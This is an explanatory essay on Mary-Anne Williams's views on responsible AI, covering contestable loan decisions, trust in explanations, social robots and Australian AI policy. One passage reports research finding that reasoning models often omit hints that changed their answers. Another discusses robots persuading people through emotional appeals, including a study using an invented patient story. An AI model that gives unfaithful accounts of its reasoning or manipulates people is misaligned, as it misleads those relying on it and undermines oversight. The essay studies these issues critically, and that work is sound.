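# Mary-Anne Williams on responsible and trustworthy AI

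## Who is Mary-Anne Williams, and what does she mean by responsible AI?

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), robots, and how people and organisations make decisions with both. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, named her its first Chief AI Scientist. She had previously made her career in universities and had argued in papers, interviews and talks for responsible AI, meaning AI that people design, deploy and oversee so that it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable to those it affects. The term is broad enough that people with opposing views could support it, so it helps to look at what she specifically asks for.

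Williams received a PhD in AI from the University of Sydney in 1994 and a master's degree in law from the University of Edinburgh in 2008. She led the Magic Lab, a robotics group at the University of Technology Sydney, for 18 years. Many of the research grants on her University of New South Wales (UNSW) profile concern how a system should reason when its information is incomplete, uncertain or changing. This matters for ethics because nobody can usefully appeal against a system's conclusion if the system cannot take it back when a fact behind it turns out to be false.

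At UNSW she founded the Business AI Lab in 2022 and led it until 2026. In UNSW Business School's *Privacy and Responsible AI*, a podcast from 2023, she explained that the lab would look past a model's error counts to its effect on business results and on society. Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced her appointment on 18 May 2026, and Reuters passed on the bank's statement that no Australian lender had created such a role before. She leads a team of researchers in machine learning, responsible AI, AI security and generative AI. (The Next Web's *CBA names AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams as Chief AI Scientist* had her joining the UNSW lab to lead this team. The team is the bank's, and the lab is what she left.)

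### Two definitions, four years apart

In *The Artificial Intelligence race*, Williams (2019) argued that Australia should try to lead in AI and made responsible AI one of four strategies for doing so. She briefly described responsible AI as AI that benefits humans and is "transparent, accountable, fair and explainable". She then said an organisation should settle how it will measure its system's success, what constraints the system needs, and whether the system supports a decision or makes it.

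*Australia's unfair advantage in the new global wave of AI innovation*, Williams's 2023 essay for the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), opens with a second, longer definition in a box. Here she defines responsible AI as a "commitment" to designing, developing, deploying and overseeing systems so that the safety, rights, values and interests of everyone with a stake come first. It means following standards and laws and considering ecological, social and economic effects, including long-term ones. It aims for technical robustness, meaning systems that are reliable, secure, resilient and sustainable. It also requires continuous monitoring for bias, changing social needs and adversarial threats, which are deliberate attempts to fool or corrupt a system.

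The box is unsigned, so the words could be hers or an editor's. They are much more likely hers, judging by the whole collection, *Responsible AI* (2023), from ATSE and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). Other contributors open with definitions that differ from one another, and several are plainly personal. One begins "For me", another includes the words "To me", and two co-authors of one essay each sign a separate definition. An editor supplying standard text is very unlikely to have written such varied and personal definitions.

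Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, Williams also asks for AI that is safe, secure and respectful of human rights, and she criticises deep learning systems that break when their data changes and that attackers can easily fool. The 2023 definition adds attention to ecological effects and to what happens after launch. It moves from listing the qualities of a system to describing what people have to keep doing to it. For example, a lender's model that treated applicants fairly in January may not do so in December if wages have moved or a different sort of customer has started applying, and under the 2023 definition somebody has to watch for that.

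The 2023 definition also drops the words transparent, explainable and accountable, and it covers fairness only as a duty to address biases. Someone who read only that definition would not learn that a person refused a loan is owed a reason. Williams still cared about this point and pressed it hard in the podcast the same year. The two definitions are best read together, but even then they leave out contestability, a principle she described in the podcast as "one of the really big ones" for her.

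### The rejected loan

Williams gives the example of an AI system that turns down a loan application. She told the UNSW Business School podcast that she would want to know why, and whether the data behind the decision was wrong or out of date. She doesn't develop the example further, but it helps distinguish four principles that people often confuse.

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's file lists her income as $58,000, from a job she left a year ago, but she now earns $84,000. The model uses the old figure, calculates that the repayments would be too high for her, and rejects her application.

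Transparency means being open about what data a system uses, how it works and when it is in use. The lender would have to tell applicants that software assesses them based on their income, existing debts and repayment history. Even if all of this were public and accurate, the woman still wouldn't know that her own file was wrong, because the information describes the system in general.

Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a particular decision. Here the lender should tell her something like "your recorded income of $58,000 is too low for the repayments on this loan". If the lender told her only that she did not meet the lending criteria, she could not spot the mistake. The first explanation is accurate even though the decision is bad, because the model correctly processed an income figure that was wrong.

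Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what the system does. Somebody at the lender has to explain why it relied on a year-old figure, and cannot blame the software or whoever supplied the data.

Contestability lets her get the loan if she qualifies for it. She can find out why the lender refused her, have the record changed to $84,000, and have the application decided again by someone who can reverse the result. Without contestability, she has a notice, a reason and the name of someone to write to, but still no loan to buy the car.

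Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* lists Australia's national AI ethics principles, which put transparency and explainability under one heading and contestability under another. Under the contestability principle, people should have a "timely process" for challenging the use or outcomes of a system that significantly affects them. This covers more than Williams's example, in which an applicant disputes a fact. Another applicant might accept every fact in the file but object to the rule, say because the model marks down anyone who has changed jobs recently. Correcting the data would not help him. He needs a reviewer who can question the model itself, which is much harder to provide.

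Williams calls contestability "a huge technical challenge, not impossible", and says business and government must invest in it or it will not happen "organically". She doesn't spell out the engineering, but the loan, the simpler case, shows roughly what it would involve. The lender must have kept the exact data and model version that produced the refusal. It must also be able to trace the $58,000 to its source and correct it there, or the old figure will return with the next update. Then it must be able to rerun the application with only the income changed. If the system includes a generative model whose answers vary between runs, a different result on the second attempt may have nothing to do with the correction.

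None of this makes the lender's first decision faster or cheaper, and most of the benefit goes to people the lender has already turned away, which is a fair reason to think the market won't supply it on its own. Williams wrote in the 2019 paper that responsible AI will develop only where government provides economic incentives and legal constraints.

### Privacy as "first base"

In the same podcast, Williams ranked privacy ahead of bias, discrimination and invented facts. She called privacy "first base" because an organisation that people do not trust will not get the data it needs to make better decisions. Her argument is more about what has to come first than about what matters most. The woman in the example can only correct her income figure by handing over a payslip, and she will hesitate if she thinks the lender will sell it or lose it.

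Williams supports privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a system from the start. She thinks AI strengthens the case for this old idea because models use the data they take in to generate new data. Peter Leonard, a technology lawyer and the other guest on the podcast, gave an example from hospitals. Staff can paste a patient's notes into ChatGPT and get a decent first draft of a discharge summary. Even if they check the draft carefully, they have already disclosed the patient's record to an outside company and can't undo that later.

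Williams does not discuss the tension between privacy by design and contestability. Privacy by design usually means collecting little data and deleting it early, while contestability means keeping the data the system used for a decision for as long as someone might appeal. A lender can reconcile the two with a fixed retention period and tight limits on who may open the file, but it has to make that choice at the design stage.

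### Do people need explanations in order to trust AI?

Williams claims on her UNSW profile that AI "cannot explain its predictions to humans", and that people need explanations before they will trust AI, act on its recommendations and accept its results.

Taken literally, the first claim is out of date, because any leading chatbot of 2025 or 2026 will fluently explain an answer on request. The important question now is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning whether it describes what actually produced the answer. Williams makes a similar point on the profile, where she also writes that even the creators of generative systems cannot fully explain what those systems do.

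Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and later ones may do better, and a quiz question is not a credit decision. Still, the finding is a problem for any lender that plans to have a chatbot write its refusal letters, because a letter could plausibly cite income when the applicant's postcode had made the difference.

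The claim about trust has a different problem, which is that people often trust AI without any explanation. Commonwealth Bank's *Research presentation at CommBank highlights the value of “beneficial friction” in AI-enabled workflows* (2026) describes a talk to bank staff by Renée Richardson Gosline of the MIT Sloan School of Management. She said that even people with moderate views of AI end up over-relying on it because they get used to how easy it makes things. She recommends building in points where a person has to stop and test the machine's answer against their own. The article gives no figures for how well this works.

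Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people solve tasks with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In a sense this supports Williams, since the explanations did increase trust, but some of that trust was unearned, which is not what she wants.

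Williams has a better argument on the same page, one that does not depend on anyone's psychology. She writes that without insight into how a system reaches its results, people cannot demonstrate how far it is safe, fair and responsible, and that regulators insist organisations show their algorithms comply with the law. This argument concerns whether a system deserves trust, and the studies do not undermine it. But it does need explanations that somebody has checked. In the loan case, someone can change the income to $84,000, leave everything else alone and run the application again. If it is still refused, low income was not the full explanation, even if the letter said it was. The process that lets a customer contest a decision also lets the lender find out whether its explanations are true, which seems to me a stronger case for contestability than the one Williams gives.

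### Her ties to the bank

Williams's links with Commonwealth Bank go back well before 2026, and her UNSW profile discloses them. It lists the bank among her past industry partners. The bank gave top-up funding to at least two of her doctoral students, who finished in 2016 and 2019. The profile also lists one former student as a senior data scientist at the bank and another as the leader of its social robotics programme. Since 2022 she has sat on the advisory board of Kit, a Commonwealth Bank company. She was therefore already advising part of a banking group when she chose a rejected loan as her example in 2023, but she still said that business would have to spend money on the problem.

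Commonwealth Bank had published its position on explaining and contesting decisions before she arrived, so none of it should be credited to her. In *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), which describes its practice at the end of December 2025, the bank requires its systems to make clear to customers when they are dealing directly with AI, with rare exceptions such as fraud work. It recommends explainability methods to developers for conventional models and requires them to record inputs and outputs for generative models. A reviewer would certainly need that record, but it does not show why a model produced a particular output. The bank also wants a named employee to be accountable for each system.

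None of the six principles in the December report covers contesting a decision, though contestability is the principle Williams cares about most. Commonwealth Bank's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, in wording from April 2025 or earlier, said that people should be able to understand a system's outputs and, "where appropriate", contest them. The December wording is only that what a system does "should be understandable". Customers can still use the bank's general complaints process, so the change does not prove that anyone lost a remedy.

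From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a law firm's guide, notes that the requirement can cover decisions where a human stays involved, and even ones that rely on a spreadsheet. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still asking for views on its guidance in May, in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). The requirement provides transparency only in a narrow sense. The woman with the car loan could learn from a privacy policy that the lender uses income data, but not that the lender has her income wrong.

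Williams's move to Commonwealth Bank gives her a chance to do what she could not do at a university. In 2023 she complained on the UNSW Business School podcast that academics are good at building models but often lack the data to stress-test them against the standards of responsible AI. The bank, with about 16 million customers, has that data. The move also means she is paid by the kind of institution her best example is about, and can no longer comment on automated lending as an outsider. That should count for more than the access to data when she speaks about banks. The bank gave her a central role in shaping its research agenda and a supporting role in applying responsible AI, and did not mention any power to stop a system she thinks is unfair. Its 2025 report gives figures for fraud alerts and staff training, but not for how many customers challenged an automated decision or how many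 of them got a different result.

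## What does she think makes a robot trustworthy?

Williams worked on robots long before she talked about rejected loans, and much of her research on trust comes from her work on social robots, which are built to interact with people in homes, workplaces or public places. She made her case in *Inside the 'Magic Lab' where robots learn how to manipulate our emotions*, an undated CIO Australia interview that appears to be from mid-2017. AI was already very good at defined problems such as playing Go or finding patterns in medical scans, but Williams argued that a robot with only that kind of ability is not fit to live among people.

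### The mail robot

Her example is a robot that carries the day's post from an office reception to the staff. While taking a letter to your office, it meets you in the corridor as you leave for coffee. It rolls straight past you, because its task is to get the letter to a room. By the measure of that task, the robot has done nothing wrong, but Williams says you would find the same behaviour "fairly unforgivable" in a person. She compares a robot that solves problems but has no emotional intelligence to "a classical psychopath".

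She also wants robots to have emotional and social intelligence. She uses the first term to mean a system's awareness of itself and of its effect on others. The mail robot would need it to recognize that rolling past you is a snub. Social intelligence covers cooperation, including getting people to help with things the robot cannot do alone. A mail robot without arms, for example, needs someone willing to open doors for it. She also imagines a vacuum cleaner that makes a game of picking up toys so that children clear the carpet for it.

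The mail robot is a better example of bad manners than of untrustworthiness. A robot that ignores you but puts every letter on the right desk deserves your trust as a postman, while one that greets you by name but loses a letter a week does not, even though you would probably like it more. Good manners also have a privacy drawback here, because to stop for you in the corridor the robot has to recognise you, probably by checking the face of everyone it passes. And if the letter is from a hospital and you are standing next to your manager, it would be more considerate not to stop.

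### Why she wants robots in public places

Williams thinks philosophers' questions about robot ethics stay "very abstract" until the philosophers work with real robots. Her lab therefore brought robots to the public. The year before the interview, Commonwealth Bank and the shopping-centre owner Stockland received Chip, a humanoid robot from the Spanish firm PAL Robotics. They worked with her university and others to study how people behave with a robot in a retail setting. CIO Australia reports no results from that trial. Her researchers also dressed up as robots and tried different greetings on people, from high-fives to hugs.

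In *Privacy First* (2019), a later field study that Williams co-authored, Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues put Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank, beside the reception desk of the Sydney Startup Hub for seven working days. Pepper greeted people who came within about 1.2 metres and explained how it would handle their data. They could register by letting it store their face, so that it would recognise them next time, or by showing it a QR code on their phone. Of 103 people, 78 chose the face, 18 chose the code and 7 left after hearing how the face option worked.

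The team had already tried the same choice online, where 274 people watched a video of the robot and 74% chose the face. Among those who registered at the hub, 81% chose it, so the lobby trial added little on the main question. But the team found problems in the lobby that the online trial could not have shown. Three people disliked bending down to type on the robot, and six described the process as slow, since Pepper took up to five minutes to give its explanations. Of the 96 people who registered at the robot, 41 never finished the second half of the process on the website.

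The follow-up survey is more worrying. Of the 31 people who answered it, 19 described themselves as particular about sharing private information, yet at least 16 of those had shared their faces with the robot. Convenience was by far the most common reason, although the robot offered little at that stage beyond jokes and selfies. However, the visitors knew they were dealing with a public university that would delete the data, and a shop could not count on the same goodwill.

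### Raising trust and matching it

*Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You* (2018), by Vitale, Tonkin, Williams and colleagues, compared a humanoid robot that enrolled people's faces with a screen kiosk that did the same job. Each machine was tested with and without an explanation of how it would process and store the data. The explanation improved people's experience of both machines but had no significant effect on their privacy concerns about either. When both machines gave the same explanation, people had significantly more privacy concerns about the kiosk than about the robot. The researchers used the findings to make recommendations for privacy policymakers. The findings also suggest that a shop collecting customers' faces might raise fewer privacy concerns by using a robot instead of a kiosk.

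In *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?*, Herse, Vitale and colleagues (2018) tested a system that recommends restaurants. They had it recommend one that was not the best choice, and measured trust by what people decided and how credible they found the source. A robot body made no difference to trust this time, but people trusted the system more when it asked about their preferences and explained its recommendation. Williams, a co-author, would normally count both as good practice, yet here they increased trust in a system that was not recommending the best restaurant. The effect may also depend on the setting. *Drivers of Social Robot's Recommendation Acceptance* (2025) found that a robot's recommendations worked well in a café and less well in a fine dining restaurant.

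More recent work suggests that having a say matters more than having information. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four videos of a coaching session. In each, a robot told a human coach what it had worked out from the client's activity tracker and calendar, including that an entry for "date night" might mean intimate activity. Telling the client more about what the robot had inferred made no significant difference to how appropriate people found its handling of privacy. Asking the client's permission beforehand raised their ratings of both privacy and trust. (The researchers used only four of the eight possible combinations of conditions, so they could not fully rule out that some of this came from the conditions interacting.)

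This supports the choice that Williams and her colleagues offered at the startup hub. But in the script the client agreed to share everything, so asking permission didn't limit what the robot could disclose. A company could get the same rise in trust from a consent screen that nearly everyone clicks through.

All three of these experiments test what increases trust, but none tests whether people end up trusting the robot the right amount. Researchers call this trust calibration, which *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) defines as matching a person's trust to the robot's true capabilities. Suppose a hospital robot gives visitors the right directions 95% of the time on the ground floor, but only 60% of the time upstairs, where builders have moved the walls. A warmer voice would make visitors follow it more readily on both floors, which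 would help them downstairs but get more of them lost upstairs. A well-calibrated robot would deliberately lower visitors' trust upstairs by telling them that it is often wrong there and that they should check the sign by the lift.

In *Using Trust to Determine User Decision Making & Task Outcome* (2021), Williams and her co-authors treat too much trust as a problem, as well as too little, because it leads people to rely too heavily on the machine. They had people play a version of the Trust Game, which measures how far players trust a partner by what they do. The trust measured in the game predicted how well people later did on a task with the machine's help.

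*Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2024) presents a model that keeps a running estimate of trust, which can't be observed directly. The model uses this estimate to choose whether the machine shows a disclaimer, asks for additional information, or does neither. In simulation, accuracy on the task was highest when the model made this choice and lowest when the machine picked at random, lower even than when it had no such features. The simulation can't show that real people would respond in the same way, but it does aim to calibrate trust, which is the right goal and one the 2018 experiments did not have.

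### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Williams wants people to be able to trust robots, and she also wants robots to be able to persuade people. She told CIO Australia that getting help from humans is "a lot about persuasion", and in the interviewer's summary of her view, robots trigger our sympathy and manipulate us into assisting them. *Bon Appetit!* (2018), another restaurant study she co-authored, starts from the premise that service industries need social robots to be persuasive. In her 2019 paper on the AI race, Williams listed the power to "manipulate people at scale" among AI's advantages over human intelligence, and a few pages later she counted the manipulation of behaviour among the risks to human rights. She probably meant the first as a capability, not a recommendation. She is almost certainly aware of the tension between trust and manipulation, since her UNSW profile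 lists an exhibit she made with Anthea Sims called "Robot Empathy & Deception Nursery".

A rough way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the appeal would still work if the person knew what the robot was doing. A robot that says "I can't reach the lift button, could you press it?" passes easily. A shopping-trolley robot that droops whenever you put back the expensive biscuits fails, because the droop only works on someone who thinks the robot is disappointed. Williams's vacuum cleaner mostly passes, because the parents know what the game is for and the children lose only a few minutes. But children are easy to persuade, and someone could use the same trick to sell them things.

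An experiment Williams co-authored fails this test. In *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021) had 115 people watch online as the robot Pepper argued that robots should work as psychologists. One group heard four reasons, including that a robot is immune to its patients' negative emotions. The other heard a made-up story in which Pepper described its tenth session with Lisa, a woman severely depressed after losing her child, whose earlier counsellors had given up on her.

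The researchers wanted to know whether an emotional appeal backfires on people who think about a question analytically. Before the video, each person wrote down an opinion of robot psychologists. The first author classed 70% of these opinions as based on feeling and the rest as based on reasoning, such as weighing pros and cons. Everyone also rated robot psychologists before and after the video on a scale from −12 to +12. Among people whose opinions were based on feeling and whose ratings rose, the average rise was 5.3 points after the story and 2.2 after the list of reasons. Among people whose opinions were based on reasoning and whose ratings fell, the average drop was 7.1 points after the story and 3.3 after the list.

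This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers split people by whether their ratings had gone up or down and compared averages within each group, which left only 17 people in the comparison that showed the backfiring. Pepper also told the story in an Indian accent and gave the reasons in a British one, so the accents may explain some of the difference. Combining the averages for men and women gives an overall fall of about 1.2 points, which means Pepper left people slightly less in favor of the idea.

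How Alam and colleagues propose to use the result matters more than its size. They propose that robots learn to classify a person's attitude during a live conversation and then pick the appeal that suits it. They recommend sticking to logic in fields such as mental health until robots can do this accurately, but their stated reason is to protect people's trust in the robot. On ethics, they raise the concern that people will have fewer heartfelt conversations with each other. They don't ask whether a robot therapist should be allowed to invent a patient, and anyone who later learned that Lisa was invented would have good reason to doubt whatever else Pepper had told them.

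Williams's own work contains a decent reply. She told the interviewer that to persuade people "you need to communicate what the problem is for which you need help". Taken strictly, that limits a robot to asking for things it really needs, which rules Lisa out. The QR code at the startup hub let people say no and still use the robot. In the trust calibration research, a machine would warn people who rely on it too much. Williams also pointed out that people will meet some robots only once, and asked, "Do you want them all to know who you are?" She didn't answer, but she had just been talking about the need to balance good service against intrusion. A robot that doesn't know who you are can't look up whether you live alone or tend to buy things when flattered.

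Anonymity protects people less than they might hope, though. The method that Alam and colleagues propose can choose an appeal from a stranger's answer to one open question, without a name or history. At the startup hub, Pepper scanned the face of each person it greeted and compared it with the faces on file before offering the QR code. This included people who then chose the code, although the robot did not add their faces to its records.

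It also matters whose interests the robot serves. Wacquez and colleagues argue that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to do harm. But the company that runs the robot does have interests of its own. One visitor to the startup hub said they chose the code because they would not hand over their face to "a service provider I can't fully trust". Customers cannot learn anything about the service provider from the robot's manner, however well it responds to social cues.

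### When the machine can move

A robot is an embodied system, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Explanations and appeals help a rejected borrower because the lender can reverse a bad decision, but they come too late for someone whose wrist a robot has broken. People in a robot's path depend on limits to its speed and force, on sensors that detect them, and on a stop button that works even when the software has failed.

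The software can also fail because somebody attacks it. In 2019 Williams warned that hackers could attack AI systems that automate tasks in nuclear power plants and energy grids, and that security failures can in extreme cases cost lives. A social robot is a much smaller target, but it operates close to people and has cameras, microphones and often motors. At the startup hub, Tonkin and colleagues stored faces only on the robot and never sent them over the internet. This is a sensible precaution against interception, but it would not stop an attacker who took over the robot. One visitor chose the QR code, fearing that face recognition systems "can get hacked easily".

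Pepper led those visitors through a fixed series of steps. By late 2026, general-purpose AI models can turn an ordinary instruction into robot movements that nobody programmed, though not yet dependably. This should make a considerate mail robot much easier to build. It may also make one easier to attack, since a misleading sign or spoken command could misdirect it without anyone breaking into its software.

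Williams says little in public about physical injury from robots. In the Magic Lab interview she wants them to work with people in "safe, fluent and enjoyable ways", but she does not discuss accidents, safety standards or emergency stops. In her 2019 paper she complains that AI has few engineering standards to ensure safety. That was fair about the software, but the International Organization for Standardization had published safety requirements for the machines themselves in its 2014 standard for personal care robots. People may also hesitate to press an emergency stop if the robot is good at winning their sympathy.

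## Where does she see the risks of AI, and what does she want done?

In her 2019 paper on the AI race, Williams turned to harms that can affect a whole country rather than one person at a time. She sorted the risks of AI into five categories, described four challenges that stop Australia from leading in the technology, and proposed four strategies. She reused the scheme in her 2023 essay for ATSE, evidently seeing no need for a sixth category after ChatGPT came out.

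### Five kinds of risk

Williams sees economic risk in automation's effects on jobs, wages and productivity. She compares AI with Britain's industrial revolution, when by her account technology boomed while wages stood still for 80 years. Many historians would say nearer 50, but even that is longer than most working lives, so the eventual gains would have been little comfort to workers at the time.

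She classes the misuse of personal data by companies and governments as a privacy risk. She mentions the data scandals at Google, Facebook, Twitter and Yahoo, and China's social credit system, which she describes as using people's data to reward some and punish others.

Safety risk arises when a system is badly designed, unreliable or unpredictable, such as image recognition software that confuses a dog with a muffin. Security risk involves deliberate interference, such as a scammer using AI to pick and deceive victims. Social risk includes biased training data, discrimination, manipulative marketing and threats to democracy.

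Williams describes security risks in the most detail. She takes three kinds, digital, physical and political, from what she calls a recent report on malicious uses of AI, which she doesn't name. It is almost certainly *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, which uses the same three headings. Her examples of digital security risks follow that report's summary nearly item by item: mass-produced spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one target), cloned voices, automated hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves through poisoned data. Under political security, she covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and deepfakes. Her physical security examples are hacked power plants and energy grids, whereas the report discusses drones and making self-driving cars crash.

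The categories overlap. She lists fakes under safety in her diagram, next to mistakes, but deepfakes under political security in her text. Surveillance appears under both privacy and security, and fraud under both security and social risk. This overlap matters to a government deciding who should act. Suppose someone releases a fake video of a state premier the night before an election. If this is a safety problem, the company behind the video tool should have built it differently. If it is a security problem, the police should look for whoever made the video. If it is a social problem, the electoral commission may need the power to order its removal.

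Williams would probably not mind the untidiness, since she wrote in 2019 that "slicing and dicing" the problem is unlikely to work, and in 2023 that Australia should address all the risks and challenges at once. But she does not rank the five, and a government with a limited budget has to choose which to address first.

### Four challenges and four strategies

Each challenge has a strategy to go with it.

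| Challenge | What worries her | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and policy | The profit motive drives AI with little oversight, while government loses influence | Set objectives for AI, regulate it and enforce the rules |
| Power and access | AI companies gain market power and control who can use their services | Stop companies using AI to build and abuse power, and give people fair access to its benefits |
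| Responsible AI | Engineers lack robust practices and standards | Design, develop and deploy responsible AI |
| Education and training | Too few people have AI skills, in law, ethics and business as well as engineering | Build education programs and national capability |

The strategy for responsible AI mostly restates the challenge. Most of the practical content is in the strategy for governance, where she calls for both economic incentives and legal limits.

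She wants legal limits because companies increasingly act as regulators and have a conflict of interest when they do. They lose money whenever they rule against themselves. For example, they look after their customers' data but also make money by exploiting it. They also decide what counts as hate speech, and in her account they built the means to deal with it only in response to crises such as mass shootings.

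Limits alone would leave Australia buying other countries' products under strict rules, so Williams also wants incentives that attract investment and skilled people. She asks for new funding and "aggressive targets" but doesn't say how much funding or what the targets should be. Her proposals on market power are even less detailed. She warns that companies can use AI-driven pricing to exploit their power and says government and business should remove barriers to entry, but she doesn't say which barriers or how.

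### Why she wants Australia to lead

The strategies are based on an argument about national power. Its premise is that whoever leads in AI gains power over whoever doesn't, including the power to shape what people see, buy and believe.

Her next premise is that Australia mostly adopts what others build. In 2018, by the count she cites, it had fewer than 30 AI start-ups and the United States had 1,394. Population explains only part of the gap, since the US still had at least three and a half times as many per person. The Australian government had just committed A$29.9 million to AI over four years. That is about A$7.5 million a year for 25 million people, or 30 cents each. Canada's C$125 million over five years came to about 68 Canadian cents per person per year. (Her chart of national AI budgets is less reliable. It credits DARPA, the US defence research agency, with US$200 billion over five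 years, when the programme DARPA announced in 2018 was worth about US$2 billion.)

She also asks whether Australia will be able to "safely import" AI that reflects the values it wants if it does not build its own. An Australian school that buys an American tutoring system also gets an American company's decisions about what a 12-year-old may ask. She concludes that being at the forefront of AI is the best way to reduce its risks.

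Her premises about power and dependence look stronger now than they did in 2019. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, counts 73 cutting-edge models released by the US and China in 2024 and 13 by all other countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone, and an Australian firm that had built its business on either model could do nothing about it.

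The step from imported values to national leadership is weaker, because a country can also set conditions on what it imports. Australia stopped making cars in 2017, but new cars sold there must still meet Australian design rules. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can yet check a model's values as directly as inspectors can crash-test a car, and an AI company might decide that a market of 28 million people is not worth a special version. Still, Williams needs to show that leading works better than setting conditions, and she doesn't compare the two.

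The 2019 paper's argument is also somewhat circular. Leading in AI is supposed to reduce the risks, and reducing the risks is supposed to let Australia compete with larger countries. This could work in practice, just as a builder's good reputation brings more customers and the money to do better work, but something has to start the cycle.

In 2023 she suggested starting from what she called Australia's "unfair advantages", business slang for strengths that rivals can't easily copy. These include stable democracy, the rule of law, good universities, a diverse population and a public that likes new technology. Most of these strengths help a country use and regulate AI more than build it. Williams admits that the public's taste for new technology also helps foreign sellers, and she complains in the same essay that Australia's spending on digital systems let other countries "swoop in" with finished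 AI products.

This complaint explains why she says a focus on "safe and responsible" AI "is not enough", even though she advocates responsible AI. (*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* was the title of a government discussion paper that year.) She still supports safety, but she worries that a country could become very good at checking other people's AI while the profits, expertise and important design decisions stay abroad. She therefore wants Australia to develop its own expertise and technology as well.

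### Would racing to lead make AI less safe?

Williams urges Australia to act with "relentless vigour" and calls waiting for more certainty the country's highest risk. In the same paper she describes AI as still more of an art than a science. If the engineering is that immature, some waiting would be sensible. Racing also gives people a reason to skip checks. A company that planned six months of testing may settle for two if a rival is about to release.

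Her texts support part of a reply. She wants Australia to compete through its laws, institutions and education rather than by training more engineers than China. She also insists that the four strategies go ahead together, so a country that raced ahead and neglected responsible AI would fail by her standard. Australia is also so far behind that its efforts are unlikely to make OpenAI or Google move faster.

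The more realistic danger is that a government eager for AI investment will weaken protections to get it. When Australia announced an AI safety regulator in November 2026, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the new standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). Arabia wants companies to train models in Australia and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. She may be right, but writers and musicians would bear much of the burden of removing it. Williams gives no rule for choosing between leading in AI and protecting people when the two conflict.

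### Can Australia build its own?

Merchant objects that Australia cannot afford to develop its own frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. She cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for doing so. The most detailed Australian proposal asks for A$4.5–5 billion over five years, which Merchant thinks would buy a model of no strategic use. If the US cut off access to its models, the Australian one would be too far behind to replace them, and if it didn't, importing would be cheaper. Australian-owned data centres would still run on American-designed chips.

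She proposes "managed dependence" instead. Australia would bargain for guaranteed access by offering things the US needs, such as processed critical minerals and sites with enough land and energy to train models.

Merchant makes a strong case against building an Australian rival to GPT or Claude, but Williams never asks for one. She wrote in 2023 that her path does not rely on "matching other countries' stride for stride". Merchant also dismisses weaker models too quickly. A weaker model is a poor defence against a hacker with a better one, but a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge summaries has no such opponent. If it lost access to American models, it could keep drafting them with last year's model on a local server. Merchant's own plan also needs Australians who can test frontier models for national security risks, which takes the kind of training Williams has been asking for since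 2019.

The objection does show that Williams says little about what Australia should build. In 2023 she cited American generative AI as proof that Australia lacked capability, which suggests she had large models in mind. If she meant smaller systems for medicine or banking, fields where she says Australia leads, the plan is affordable, but Australia would still depend on the US for the most capable models.

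### What Australia has done since

For a while the government moved away from the legal part of what Williams proposed. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. One would have required organisations to give people a way to challenge an AI system's use or outcomes. Williams had called for this contestability a year earlier. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, called for a pause on the guardrails.

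The government dropped them in its National AI Plan that December. *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) calls this a "major reversal". The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), keeps existing laws as the foundation and leaves existing regulators in charge of their own fields. There is a decent case for this, since a financial regulator knows more about lending than a new AI office would. But it leaves gaps wherever the old laws never anticipated a machine making the decision.

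The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) is closer to Williams's view on building AI, and its aims include "building sovereign capability in AI". The law firm White & Case complained in its *Australia's National AI Plan* that the government had not explained how it would balance this aim against attracting foreign investment. Researchers wanted more money. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, from July 2026, warned that Australia's investment in research and development had been falling for over a decade and that private data centres were no substitute.

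The government also created an AI Safety Institute to test new models, study their risks and advise ministers and regulators. By Merchant's figures, it receives A$7.5 million a year, or about 27 cents per person. Williams mocked almost exactly the same yearly amount in 2019, when the population was smaller and it came to 30 cents a head. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier money was for AI in general rather than a single institute. Canada spends about the same per person on its own institute, and Britain roughly seven times as much.

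Merchant wants the Australian institute to specialise in national security, where she thinks its work would be most valuable to the US. That might give it better access to American models, but it would leave less time to work on the biased or mistaken decisions that most concern Williams.

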